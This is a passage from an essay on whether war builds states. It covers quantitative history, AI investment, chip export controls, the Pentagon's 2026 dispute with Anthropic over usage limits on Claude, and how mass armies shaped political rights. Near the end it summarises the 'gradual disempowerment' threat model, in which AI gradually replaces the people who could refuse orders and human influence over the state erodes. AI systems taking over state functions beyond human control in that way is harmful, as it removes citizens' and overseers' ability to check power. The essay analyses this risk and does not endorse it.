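A year earlier, the team had tested the alternative explanation that large states make better weapons, and found that neither the size of a society nor the sophistication of its government had a detectable effect. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, from types of armour to fortifications, and tested what predicted the total a century later. World population, iron, cavalry and closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia all predicted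 it, and farm productivity did so less reliably. Arabia, for example, had only fairly small polities early in the first millennium, but adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE as its trade with the Persian and Roman worlds grew.

Both studies count one thing as a cause of another if its past level helps predict the other's future level, even after accounting for the other's own past. By this test, weapons helped predict complexity, but complexity did not help predict weapons. If the results are right, the influence ran mainly from military technology to the state. The history of cavalry supports this reading, since stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare and the farming empires to their south had to respond.

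### What the Seshat results leave open

Horses and iron also had uses outside war. Iron tools raised harvests, as the 2022 paper acknowledges, and horses carried messages, officials and supplies. The paper attributes the small size of the Aztec Empire, which covered less than 30,000 square kilometres, mainly to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. If transport limited the Aztecs, better transport may explain part of the statistical effect attributed to cavalry.

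The measure of war is also indirect. The databank records military technology, and the researchers treat a wide range of it as a sign of intense warfare. They report a correlation above 0.9 between the two, which supports the measure, but a society can get good armour through trade. The analysis is somewhat circular too. Professional soldiers and officers are two of the 11 features of specialised government, and army ranks count toward hierarchy, so military technology is partly predicting military organisation.

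The way Seshat codes historical evidence has long been a worry. In 2021 a team that included Turchin retracted a 2019 Nature paper that used Seshat to study belief in moralising gods, after critics showed that its result depended on treating a lack of evidence for the belief as evidence that the belief was absent. The studies of war handle gaps in their predictors better, by trying many plausible values for the missing data. But the gaps are probably not random, since a society that left few written records probably also had fewer officials.

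The 35 regions also did not develop independently. Mounted warfare began in one place and spread. This helps rule out the idea that large states created it, but it also makes the study's strongest result depend heavily on one historical episode. Writing systems, religions and methods of administration spread along many of the same routes. Turchin and colleagues tested some of these and found little effect, and in the 2021 paper they accept that an unmeasured factor could still be responsible. With one observation per century, the data can also fail to show that a government reformed twenty years before it bought weapons.

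Few other researchers have checked the findings with different data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, counted eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, six of which used Seshat.

The two studies are still the best evidence that military technology often came before large states, but they are weaker evidence that the fighting itself built those states. They also fit some periods better than others, because before modern times a stateless society could make individual weapons and armour as easily as an empire could, whereas a modern navy is much harder to build without a state.

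### Small states that survived

Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, found that small states remained common in Europe after 1500. They should have become rare if expensive wars favoured large states. He mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790, counting any territory that could tax, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation, so free cities and tiny principalities in the Holy Roman Empire count as states alongside France. The typical state remained small throughout the period, and small states were more likely to survive than large ones.

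Abramson argues that before mass conscription, a rich city could hire an army. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. Trade gave townspeople the means to stay independent, so regions with many towns broke into small states. Because politics also affects where towns grow, he tested this using changes in how well the climate suited wheat, which affected how many people a region could feed but did not depend on its rulers. He again found that more towns led to smaller states.

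Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues replied in *War Did Make States* (2023) that Abramson had tested a theory about war without using data on wars. They combined his maps with records of conflicts between 1490 and 1790 and found that warfare was strongly linked to the territorial growth of the great powers. But they found little support for the idea that conquest alone eliminated weak states.

Both findings can be right. On a map with one France and a hundred free cities, the typical state is small, even if France holds most of the land. Most people might still live under a government that war had enlarged. Abramson's result therefore does little to weaken the claim that war built the great powers, but it counts against any theory in which competition quickly eliminates every state that lacks a large army. Hired troops and allies could protect a small state for centuries. His data end at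 the French Revolution, however, and the European system consolidated much more after that.

### Wars that left weak states

Wars in Latin America mostly did not produce strong states. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that governments there paid for their wars with foreign loans, customs duties and printed money, and so avoided taxing elites. Those elites were often too divided to want a strong central government. In his view, war gives a state an opportunity to grow only if the state is already organised enough to use it.

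Argentina is a good test because it fought a costly war in conditions that resembled those of early modern Europe. This was the War of the Triple Alliance, in which Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay fought Paraguay from 1865 to 1870. According to *Paying for War and Building States*, British merchants to whom Argentina owed money then pleaded for an overhaul of the tax system. The ranchers who dominated the ruling coalition were themselves debtors, and they refused, so the war and the debt did not lead to tax reform.

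Jeffrey Herbst made a different argument about Africa in *States and Power in Africa* (2000). Land was plentiful and people were few, so governing distant territory was expensive, and people who disliked a ruler could often move away. After independence, African governments agreed to respect the colonial borders, and other countries recognised them. A government could therefore lose control of much of its countryside without a neighbour annexing it.

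Africa is weaker evidence against Tilly's theory than it first appears. His theory assumes that rulers fear losing territory, and Herbst describes rulers who seldom had to. For the same reason, Africa does not meet Dafoe's condition that competition be intense. Argentina is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it faced that pressure and its institutions still did not change.

### When money decided battles

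Gennaioli and Voth point out that medieval Europe and precolonial Bali had frequent wars without developing highly capable governments. They also include ancient China, which is less convincing because its wars ended in a unified and durable empire. Their explanation is that war builds a state's ability to tax only when success in war depends on money.

An efficient tax system makes a country more valuable to conquer. If money does little to decide battles, a ruler who builds such a system may be building it for a conqueror, and poorer neighbours have good reason to attack him. War then discourages rulers from building strong states. As money becomes more important, a ruler with a united country gains by investing in tax collection, because higher revenue makes him harder to beat. A ruler who would first have to overcome powerful nobles or separate provinces may decide that he can't catch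 up, and invest less than before. Money has to matter a great deal before all rulers in the model build up their tax systems.

The paper argues that Europe went through this change as cannon, new fortresses, permanent armies and professional navies made war more expensive. Its data cover 374 battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650, it consistently won more often than its opponent, and its chances improved as its advantage in revenue grew.

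The contrast between the two periods is uncertain. The regressions with a full set of controls included only 38 battles from before 1650, compared with 215 from after it. The estimated effect of money was about 0.45 in the first period and 0.62 in the second, but the first estimate is so imprecise that the true effects could have been the same. There is reasonable evidence that money helped after 1650, but only thin evidence that it had not helped before.

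Tax records fit the model better. Between 1500 and 1780, the average English person's yearly tax bill rose from about 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages to 15.5 days. In the Ottoman Empire, it fell from 1.7 days to 1.5. After 1650, taxes fell relative to wages in a third of the half-century periods for internally divided states and in an eighth of the periods for more united states. These figures come from only 17 states, and many other things changed in those years, so Gennaioli and Voth claim only that the pattern is consistent with their theory.

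Their explanation also includes the bargains Tilly described. Local power holders resist central taxation less if they keep a say over the revenue, so a ruler can sometimes collect more by accepting limits on his power. Consistent with this, the economist Mark Dincecco found that European governments under such limits collected more tax between 1650 and 1913 than absolute or fragmented ones did.

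This helps explain why the Seshat studies and the European evidence point in different directions. The more a military technology costs, the more access to it depends on existing institutions. Horsemen without a state could threaten an empire, so the threat could come before the larger government. By the eighteenth century, even a smaller English warship cost more than the largest industrial companies had in capital. A state without a working tax system could not buy a fleet of them, however badly it needed one.

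War therefore shaped institutions most where rulers risked losing territory, could prevent the loss with money, and had to raise that money from their own subjects. Even then, the pressure worked only on governments with enough control to respond. After Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, it replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials, suppressed the assembly that represented local interests, and more than doubled the revenue. Poland needed reform at least as much, but its assembly of nobles required unanimity and the reforms failed. Its revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to about a twentieth by 1780. Poland's institutions left it unable to compete, and its neighbours divided the country among themselves.

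## Whether the military or the market leads in AI

Eighteenth-century navies could outspend any company, but a few American companies now spend far more on AI than any defence ministry does. AI is therefore a hard test for the claim that rivalry between armed states shapes economic institutions more than those institutions shape military power. A company that sells mostly to civilians has little obvious reason to let generals decide what it builds. But a government can influence an industry by means other than spending, such as restricting its trade, dictating contract terms or threatening to shut it out.

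### Who pays and who invents

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so a single year gives a fairer comparison. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is up to $740 billion, though some of it is for things like warehouses.

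Defence spending on AI is harder to count, because programmes for ships, aircraft and intelligence include software that isn't listed separately. Scharre put AI at about 1 percent of the US defence budget. If that share still held, the $1.5 trillion request for 2027 would include about $15 billion for AI, or 2 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The share has probably risen since then. But the $53.6 billion drone initiative, even if all of it counted as AI spending, would equal only about 7 percent of the companies' figure. Contracts with AI developers are smaller still. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, roughly what Amazon planned to spend every eight hours in 2026.

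Companies also do most of the inventing. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on one subsidiary, DeepMind. Around 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago.

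In the 1950s the US Navy's research office funded the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the work at the early AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Military demand also supported the first computer chips. According to figures that the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made in 1962, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third because the civilian market had grown quickly.

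Civilian demand then took the technology in directions the armed forces had not planned. In the 1980s DARPA spent about $1 billion on a programme that missed most of its goals, which included a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots. The image-recognition system that began the current boom in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Military competition helped create the computer industry, but it can't explain most of what the industry has done since.

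### How electricity reached armies

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe have a theory of how armed forces benefit from technologies they don't lead. They look at general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, whereas most research on military innovation looks at particular weapons, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear bombs. They expect general-purpose technologies to have broad military effects that come late and depend heavily on gains in civilian productivity. They also expect the largest advantage to go to the armed forces of countries with a strong industry in the technology.

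Electricity is their main case, and its history shows why the effects take so long. Practical generators existed by the 1870s. The US Navy first lit a ship with electricity in 1883, and in the 1890s it was still comparing electric motors with steam engines for turning gun turrets. Each use needed further inventions and crews who could maintain them. Electricity ran submarines under water and carried radio messages by the First World War, and it powered radar by the Second World War.

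An air force planner in 1930 who counted only electrical weapons would have missed electricity's indirect effects, which were at least as important. Most aircraft of the Second World War were made largely of aluminium, which takes enormous amounts of power to smelt. In the 1930s the US government began building the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams on the Columbia River to create jobs, water farmland and supply cheap electricity. During the war the dams powered the smelters that supplied aircraft factories.

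Applied to AI, the theory supports Scharre's view that the largest gains in national power may come through the civilian economy. Hegseth's rule that the newest models must reach the armed forces within 30 days doesn't avoid the delay, because units still have to change how they train, plan and share information, which is harder than delivering software.

In this account, a country's economic institutions determine how strong its armed forces can become, which reverses the direction of influence in the first claim. The account is consistent with Dafoe's broader theory, in which both economic competition and war select technologies. War still has influence, as the British grid showed. A government that accepts Ding and Dafoe's theory also has a military reason to support its AI companies, even if they never build a weapon.

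### Lindsay's doubts about AI in war

Commercial success may not carry over to the battlefield. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of an object in a photograph. AI makes prediction easy, but it still needs good data, and somebody has to decide what matters. A forecast can give the chance of rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

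Commerce provides unusually good data and clear goals. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps, records of millions of earlier trips and a clear goal. Institutions such as technical standards, contracts and courts support these conditions. In war, the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics. Wars are also rare, and people fighting on the same side often disagree about their aims.

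Lindsay tested this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had set out for tasks that suit machine learning. War complicated all eight, and only tolerance for error looked easier to meet there. Another condition was that what the machine learns should not change quickly. AI will undermine that condition if it makes war faster, as its supporters expect.

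He also revived an argument that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s when resigning from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software realistically before it was needed. Programmers had repaired other military software in the field, but would have no time to do so in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

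Progress since 2023 has made some of these doubts outdated. Lindsay called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction", but AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One of the eight conditions was that a task should not need long chains of reasoning or broad background knowledge, and current models handle both. Parnas found it inconceivable that anyone could convincingly prove even a small part of the missile-defence software correct. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries.

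The lack of data is also less severe than it was. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone video from the front since 2022. This footage helps with recognising a tank, but much less with predicting how a different enemy would behave in a different war.

Parnas also pointed out that a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires, and nobody can write a complete specification for an enemy who will change tactics on the day. Progress in proof-writing doesn't solve this. Judgement also remains a problem. A more capable model can work out how to take a town, but whether the town is worth the lives that would be lost is a political question.

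Lindsay accepts that armed forces already use AI, and explains that it works where an organisation has made the problem stable, as in logistics, administration and much of intelligence. The Pentagon's use of Claude fits this. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises in Korean a BBC story that staff used Claude for research and intelligence analysis, including inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses information. Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to take on more formal procedures to make it work. If so, a technology developed commercially will change military institutions, which is again the reverse of the first claim.

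### Export controls and military-civil fusion

Military rivalry has changed the market most directly through the chip trade. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing China's military modernisation. The restrictions also applied to civilian buyers, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a model for choosing military targets. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, including the one DeepSeek used.

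Commercial interests have pushed back, sometimes successfully. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, another of Nvidia's chips for China. That summer, after Nvidia lobbied, the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of a much more powerful chip, the H200, for 25 percent, though the payment would not reduce any danger the chip poses to American forces.

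Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them avoid importing any. Since 19 November 2026, the controls have also required exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

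Without the rivalry with China, the US government would have little reason to stop one of its most valuable companies from selling to the world's second-largest economy. This is the strongest evidence in AI for the first claim. The reversals of 2025 weaken that evidence, since they show that officials will trade some security for revenue when a company presses them hard enough.

China's government has tried to direct the market through a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research, private industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 became chairman of a new commission to oversee it. American officials often cite the policy to justify broad export controls, since a civilian buyer in China might pass technology to the army.

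The policy also shows how much the Chinese army depends on companies it didn't create. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University studied nearly 350 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state-owned defence enterprises. Xi's government can put far more pressure on these companies than an American president can put on Google, but it still needs their expertise, which most of them developed by selling to civilians.

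### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, military and commercial interests came into open conflict in 2026 over two limits on the use of Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the defence department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so they existed only in the contract. The department had not treated them as a security problem, and had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

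In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace the limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum required an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, under a heading that contrasts "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum also ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The second argument is close to Lindsay's.

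The department objected to Anthropic having a say in military operations, and Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic denied wanting any such role. Its head of policy said in sworn testimony that the company had offered a clause, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, that disclaimed any right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

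On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. The second threat treats as essential a company that the first treats as too dangerous to use. Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

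On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

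Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy and had denied it a fair process. She also found no dispute that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin did not question the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

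The other case went better for the government. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised.

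The government's case doesn't depend on proving bad faith. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty an armed force faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust were sufficient grounds. The concern about dependence is reasonable, but it is a much better reason to choose another supplier than to bar every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

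On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to take it up, because that court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

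By then the department had already replaced Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but the BBC reported on 5 October that the removal had been delayed because Claude was in many systems. Google, xAI and OpenAI took on more of the work. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir runs one of the main systems that used Claude.

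Other parts of the government kept dealing with the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. By June, agencies were eager for Mythos, but the White House had not told them whether they could have it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

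So the department removed a supplier that would not accept its terms, but it failed to make the supplier accept them. It could do without Claude because competing companies were selling similar models. Competition among companies usually weakens a government's control over an industry, but here it strengthened the department's position. The episode also supports the first claim, for a reason that has little to do with technology. The appeals court cited the ongoing fighting as a reason not to interfere with the department, so war increased the executive's freedom to act against a company at home.

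Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute to the earlier tensions over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone video. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and Google let its contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and Google is now one of the suppliers replacing Anthropic. In both cases, a company's refusal had much less effect on what the armed forces could do than on the company's own work.

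### Firms as power brokers

Another view is that the largest technology companies have become independent powers that neither serve the military nor simply follow the market. Chesterman argues that AI is shifting economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. States outside the European Union have hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and government lawyers who try to apply existing laws face company lawyers who are far better equipped. He compares today's companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army.

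Companies also influence how governments see rival countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race with China took hold in the United States, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would also benefit from such measures, and from the lighter regulation that politicians justify by the same race. If companies help persuade officials that a race is under way, some of the military pressure on the market originates with companies themselves.

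The Anthropic dispute only partly supports this view. Anthropic, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, publicly refused the Pentagon and kept its terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, as did trade associations whose members include its competitors. But Anthropic lost the work, and it told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

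A company has more power when nobody else can supply what it sells. In 2022 Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, and had no real alternative. Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, so he, rather than any government, decided whether an ally of the United States could carry out the attack. The Pentagon faced nothing comparable over Claude. It might if one developer moved far enough ahead of the others, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests how it would respond.

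The East India Company's history supports that guess. The company was useful to the British state for more than two centuries, and Parliament tightened control over it in stages as its power grew. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

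## What happens to political rights when armies need fewer people

The Pentagon could remove Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. Soldiers and taxpayers have also bargained with governments, most successfully when rulers could not replace them. Tilly's account of European states depends on such bargains, and it implies that a government that can fight and raise revenue with few people has less reason to grant rights to everyone else.

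In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that the state uses for war. He expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal, because their rulers need willing service from many people, and those people have weapons and know how to use them. He expected more inequality where a few specialists do the fighting. The French army included about 16 percent of France's population in 1918, while active-duty American forces today make up about 0.4 percent of the US population.

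### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

George Orwell made a related argument about the price of weapons in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He thought that despotism generally tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, whereas a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical, and rifles, muskets and hand grenades democratic. People could make muskets almost anywhere, which in his view made the American and French revolutions possible. Because only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, he expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them and leave everyone else with no power to revolt.

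That forecast was largely wrong. Dozens of colonies became independent over the next few decades, and France lost Algeria two years after testing its first atomic bomb. Guerrillas could still wage war with rifles, even though nuclear weapons dominated relations between the great powers.

The number of people a weapon needs may matter more than its price. Battleships were among the most expensive weapons of their time, yet each needed a crew of about a thousand or more. The German revolution of 1918 began when battleship crews refused to sail for a last battle against the British, and the Kaiser's rule ended within two weeks. A government could buy a hundred thousand autonomous drones without recruiting a hundred thousand operators who might refuse an order. Andreski's ratio would then fall, even if the drones were cheap enough for rebels to buy and therefore democratic by Orwell's rule.

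*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes an older example from a study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite, who fought from chariots, had bronze weapons. Iron later armed massed infantry, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. This pattern is hard to accept as a general rule. Peasants armed with iron often ended up in an emperor's army, and Turchin and colleagues found that iron and cavalry together strongly predicted larger states with more levels of hierarchy.

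### Railways and the mass army

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, asked what allowed states to raise mass armies. They compared the army sizes of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. They looked for jumps in size at three dates: 1789, the start of the French Revolution, whose leaders called the whole nation to arms; 1859, when France made the first significant use of railways in a war; and 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. The estimates allow for lasting differences between countries, such as Russia's size.

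| Years from | Average change in army size | Average change in share of population in the army |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859 | 2.0 million more | 2.1 percentage points more |
| 1970 | 1.2 million fewer | 2.0 percentage points fewer |

Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Track length accounts statistically for most of the jump in army size in 1859, as we would expect if railways caused it. Causation could also run the other way, if governments built more track because they were planning large wars. But the link remained when each great power's network was predicted from the railways of neighbours that were not great powers.

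Even in France, the revolution affected army size less than many political scientists have assumed. The French army peaked at about 364,000 soldiers in the 1740s, 732,000 in 1794 and 800,000 in 1812. By 1918 it was 6.6 times larger than in 1812. The idea of the nation in arms therefore came several generations before the mass army. Conscription that the rich could not buy their way out of also came late, except in Prussia and, briefly, in revolutionary France.

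The journal version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), reaches the same conclusions about railways, precision weapons and the revolution. The evidence on precision weapons is the weakest, because great powers fought few wars after 1970. The estimated effect also varies too much with the method to be well established. In the 2012 draft, having cruise missiles was associated with about 430,000 fewer soldiers in one estimate and 3.9 million fewer in another that also controlled for factors such as population and income. In a 2013 revision, Onorato and colleagues accepted that the result on precision weapons needs more caveats than the one on railways. Britain also ended conscription in 1960, before the date they chose, because it had decided to rely more on nuclear weapons.

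The war in Ukraine is further evidence against the claim that precision weapons make mass armies obsolete. Both sides have cruise missiles and huge numbers of drones, yet by early 2025 Ukraine had nearly 900,000 people under arms. That is more than 2 percent of its population, compared with wartime averages of 1.6 to 1.8 percent for the great powers in the seventeenth through nineteenth centuries. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have brought back conscription since 2015. AI may eventually let armies fight with few people, but large wars still require mass armies.

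### Votes and taxes after mass wars

The best evidence that mass armies changed politics concerns taxes. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued that people demanded higher taxes on the rich when the state conscripted the poor. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Top rates rose much less in countries that did not mobilise for the First World War. In a later study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries, Scheve and Stasavage found that wars fought with mass armies raised top rates, while extending the vote had little effect by itself.

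But governments at war also need money, and the rich have more of it, so high tax rates don't prove that anyone struck a bargain. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's most redistributive tax systems, though it is only a partial exception because it kept a large conscript army.

The evidence on voting is more mixed. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, about 40 percent of whom had lacked it, and to most women over 30. Servicemen could vote from 19. Supporters pointed to the sacrifices of soldiers and women war workers, but the age limit for women excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, without a mass war. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

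Autocrats could also rely on conscription for decades without giving people much say in government. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. Japan introduced it in 1873 and gave all adult men the vote only in 1925. Prussia, which had conscripted widely since 1813, kept an electoral system that favoured rich taxpayers until 1918.

A rival explanation is that rulers extend the vote because they fear revolution. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions broke out in other countries. If this explanation is right, military service matters partly because it trains people who might revolt, and a government could face the same threat without a mass army.

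Political rights may also help to create large armies, since people may fight more willingly for a state in which they have a say. In the main estimates by Onorato and colleagues, democracies at war had 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points more of their population in the army than other great powers did, although some of their other estimates were weaker. A correlation between mass armies and broad rights could therefore arise because either one encouraged the other.

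Mass war probably helped raise taxes on the rich, and it sometimes sped up extensions of the vote that people were already demanding. It was neither necessary nor sufficient for broad political rights.

### How AI could weaken the bargain

Several recent works extend the argument to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. The part about the state runs roughly as follows:

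1. States need citizens to pay taxes, do the work and serve as soldiers, so they have reasons to educate them and share some power with them.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and tax revenue comes increasingly from the profits it generates.
3. AI also replaces soldiers, police and officials who could have refused an order, while better surveillance helps the government stop protests early.
4. Governments that keep people in these roles risk falling behind their rivals, so military and economic competition speeds up the change.
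5. Taking rights away now costs the government much less.

Elections might continue while officials rely on AI to tell them what to propose, write the legislation and carry it out. The process doesn't require an AI system to rebel or a politician to plan the outcome. The fourth step, Dafoe's mechanism, makes it hard for one country to stop the process alone.

*The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. Some states with large oil revenues neglect their people because they don't need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace workers to have a similar effect on many more countries. A few companies would earn most of the income, governments would live on taxes from those companies, and spending on schools would no longer bring in revenue. People without wages would lose the means to demand anything. A government that taxed AI companies to support these people might fall behind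 a rival that did not. Governments would also lack the reason oil states have to prepare for the day their revenue ends, because AI won't run out as oil does.

The comparison with oil is useful because researchers can check it, and outcomes vary widely among oil-rich countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, just over $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced, arguing that a credible threat of revolt made rulers spend more on welfare. This explanation makes AI's effect on policing and surveillance especially important.

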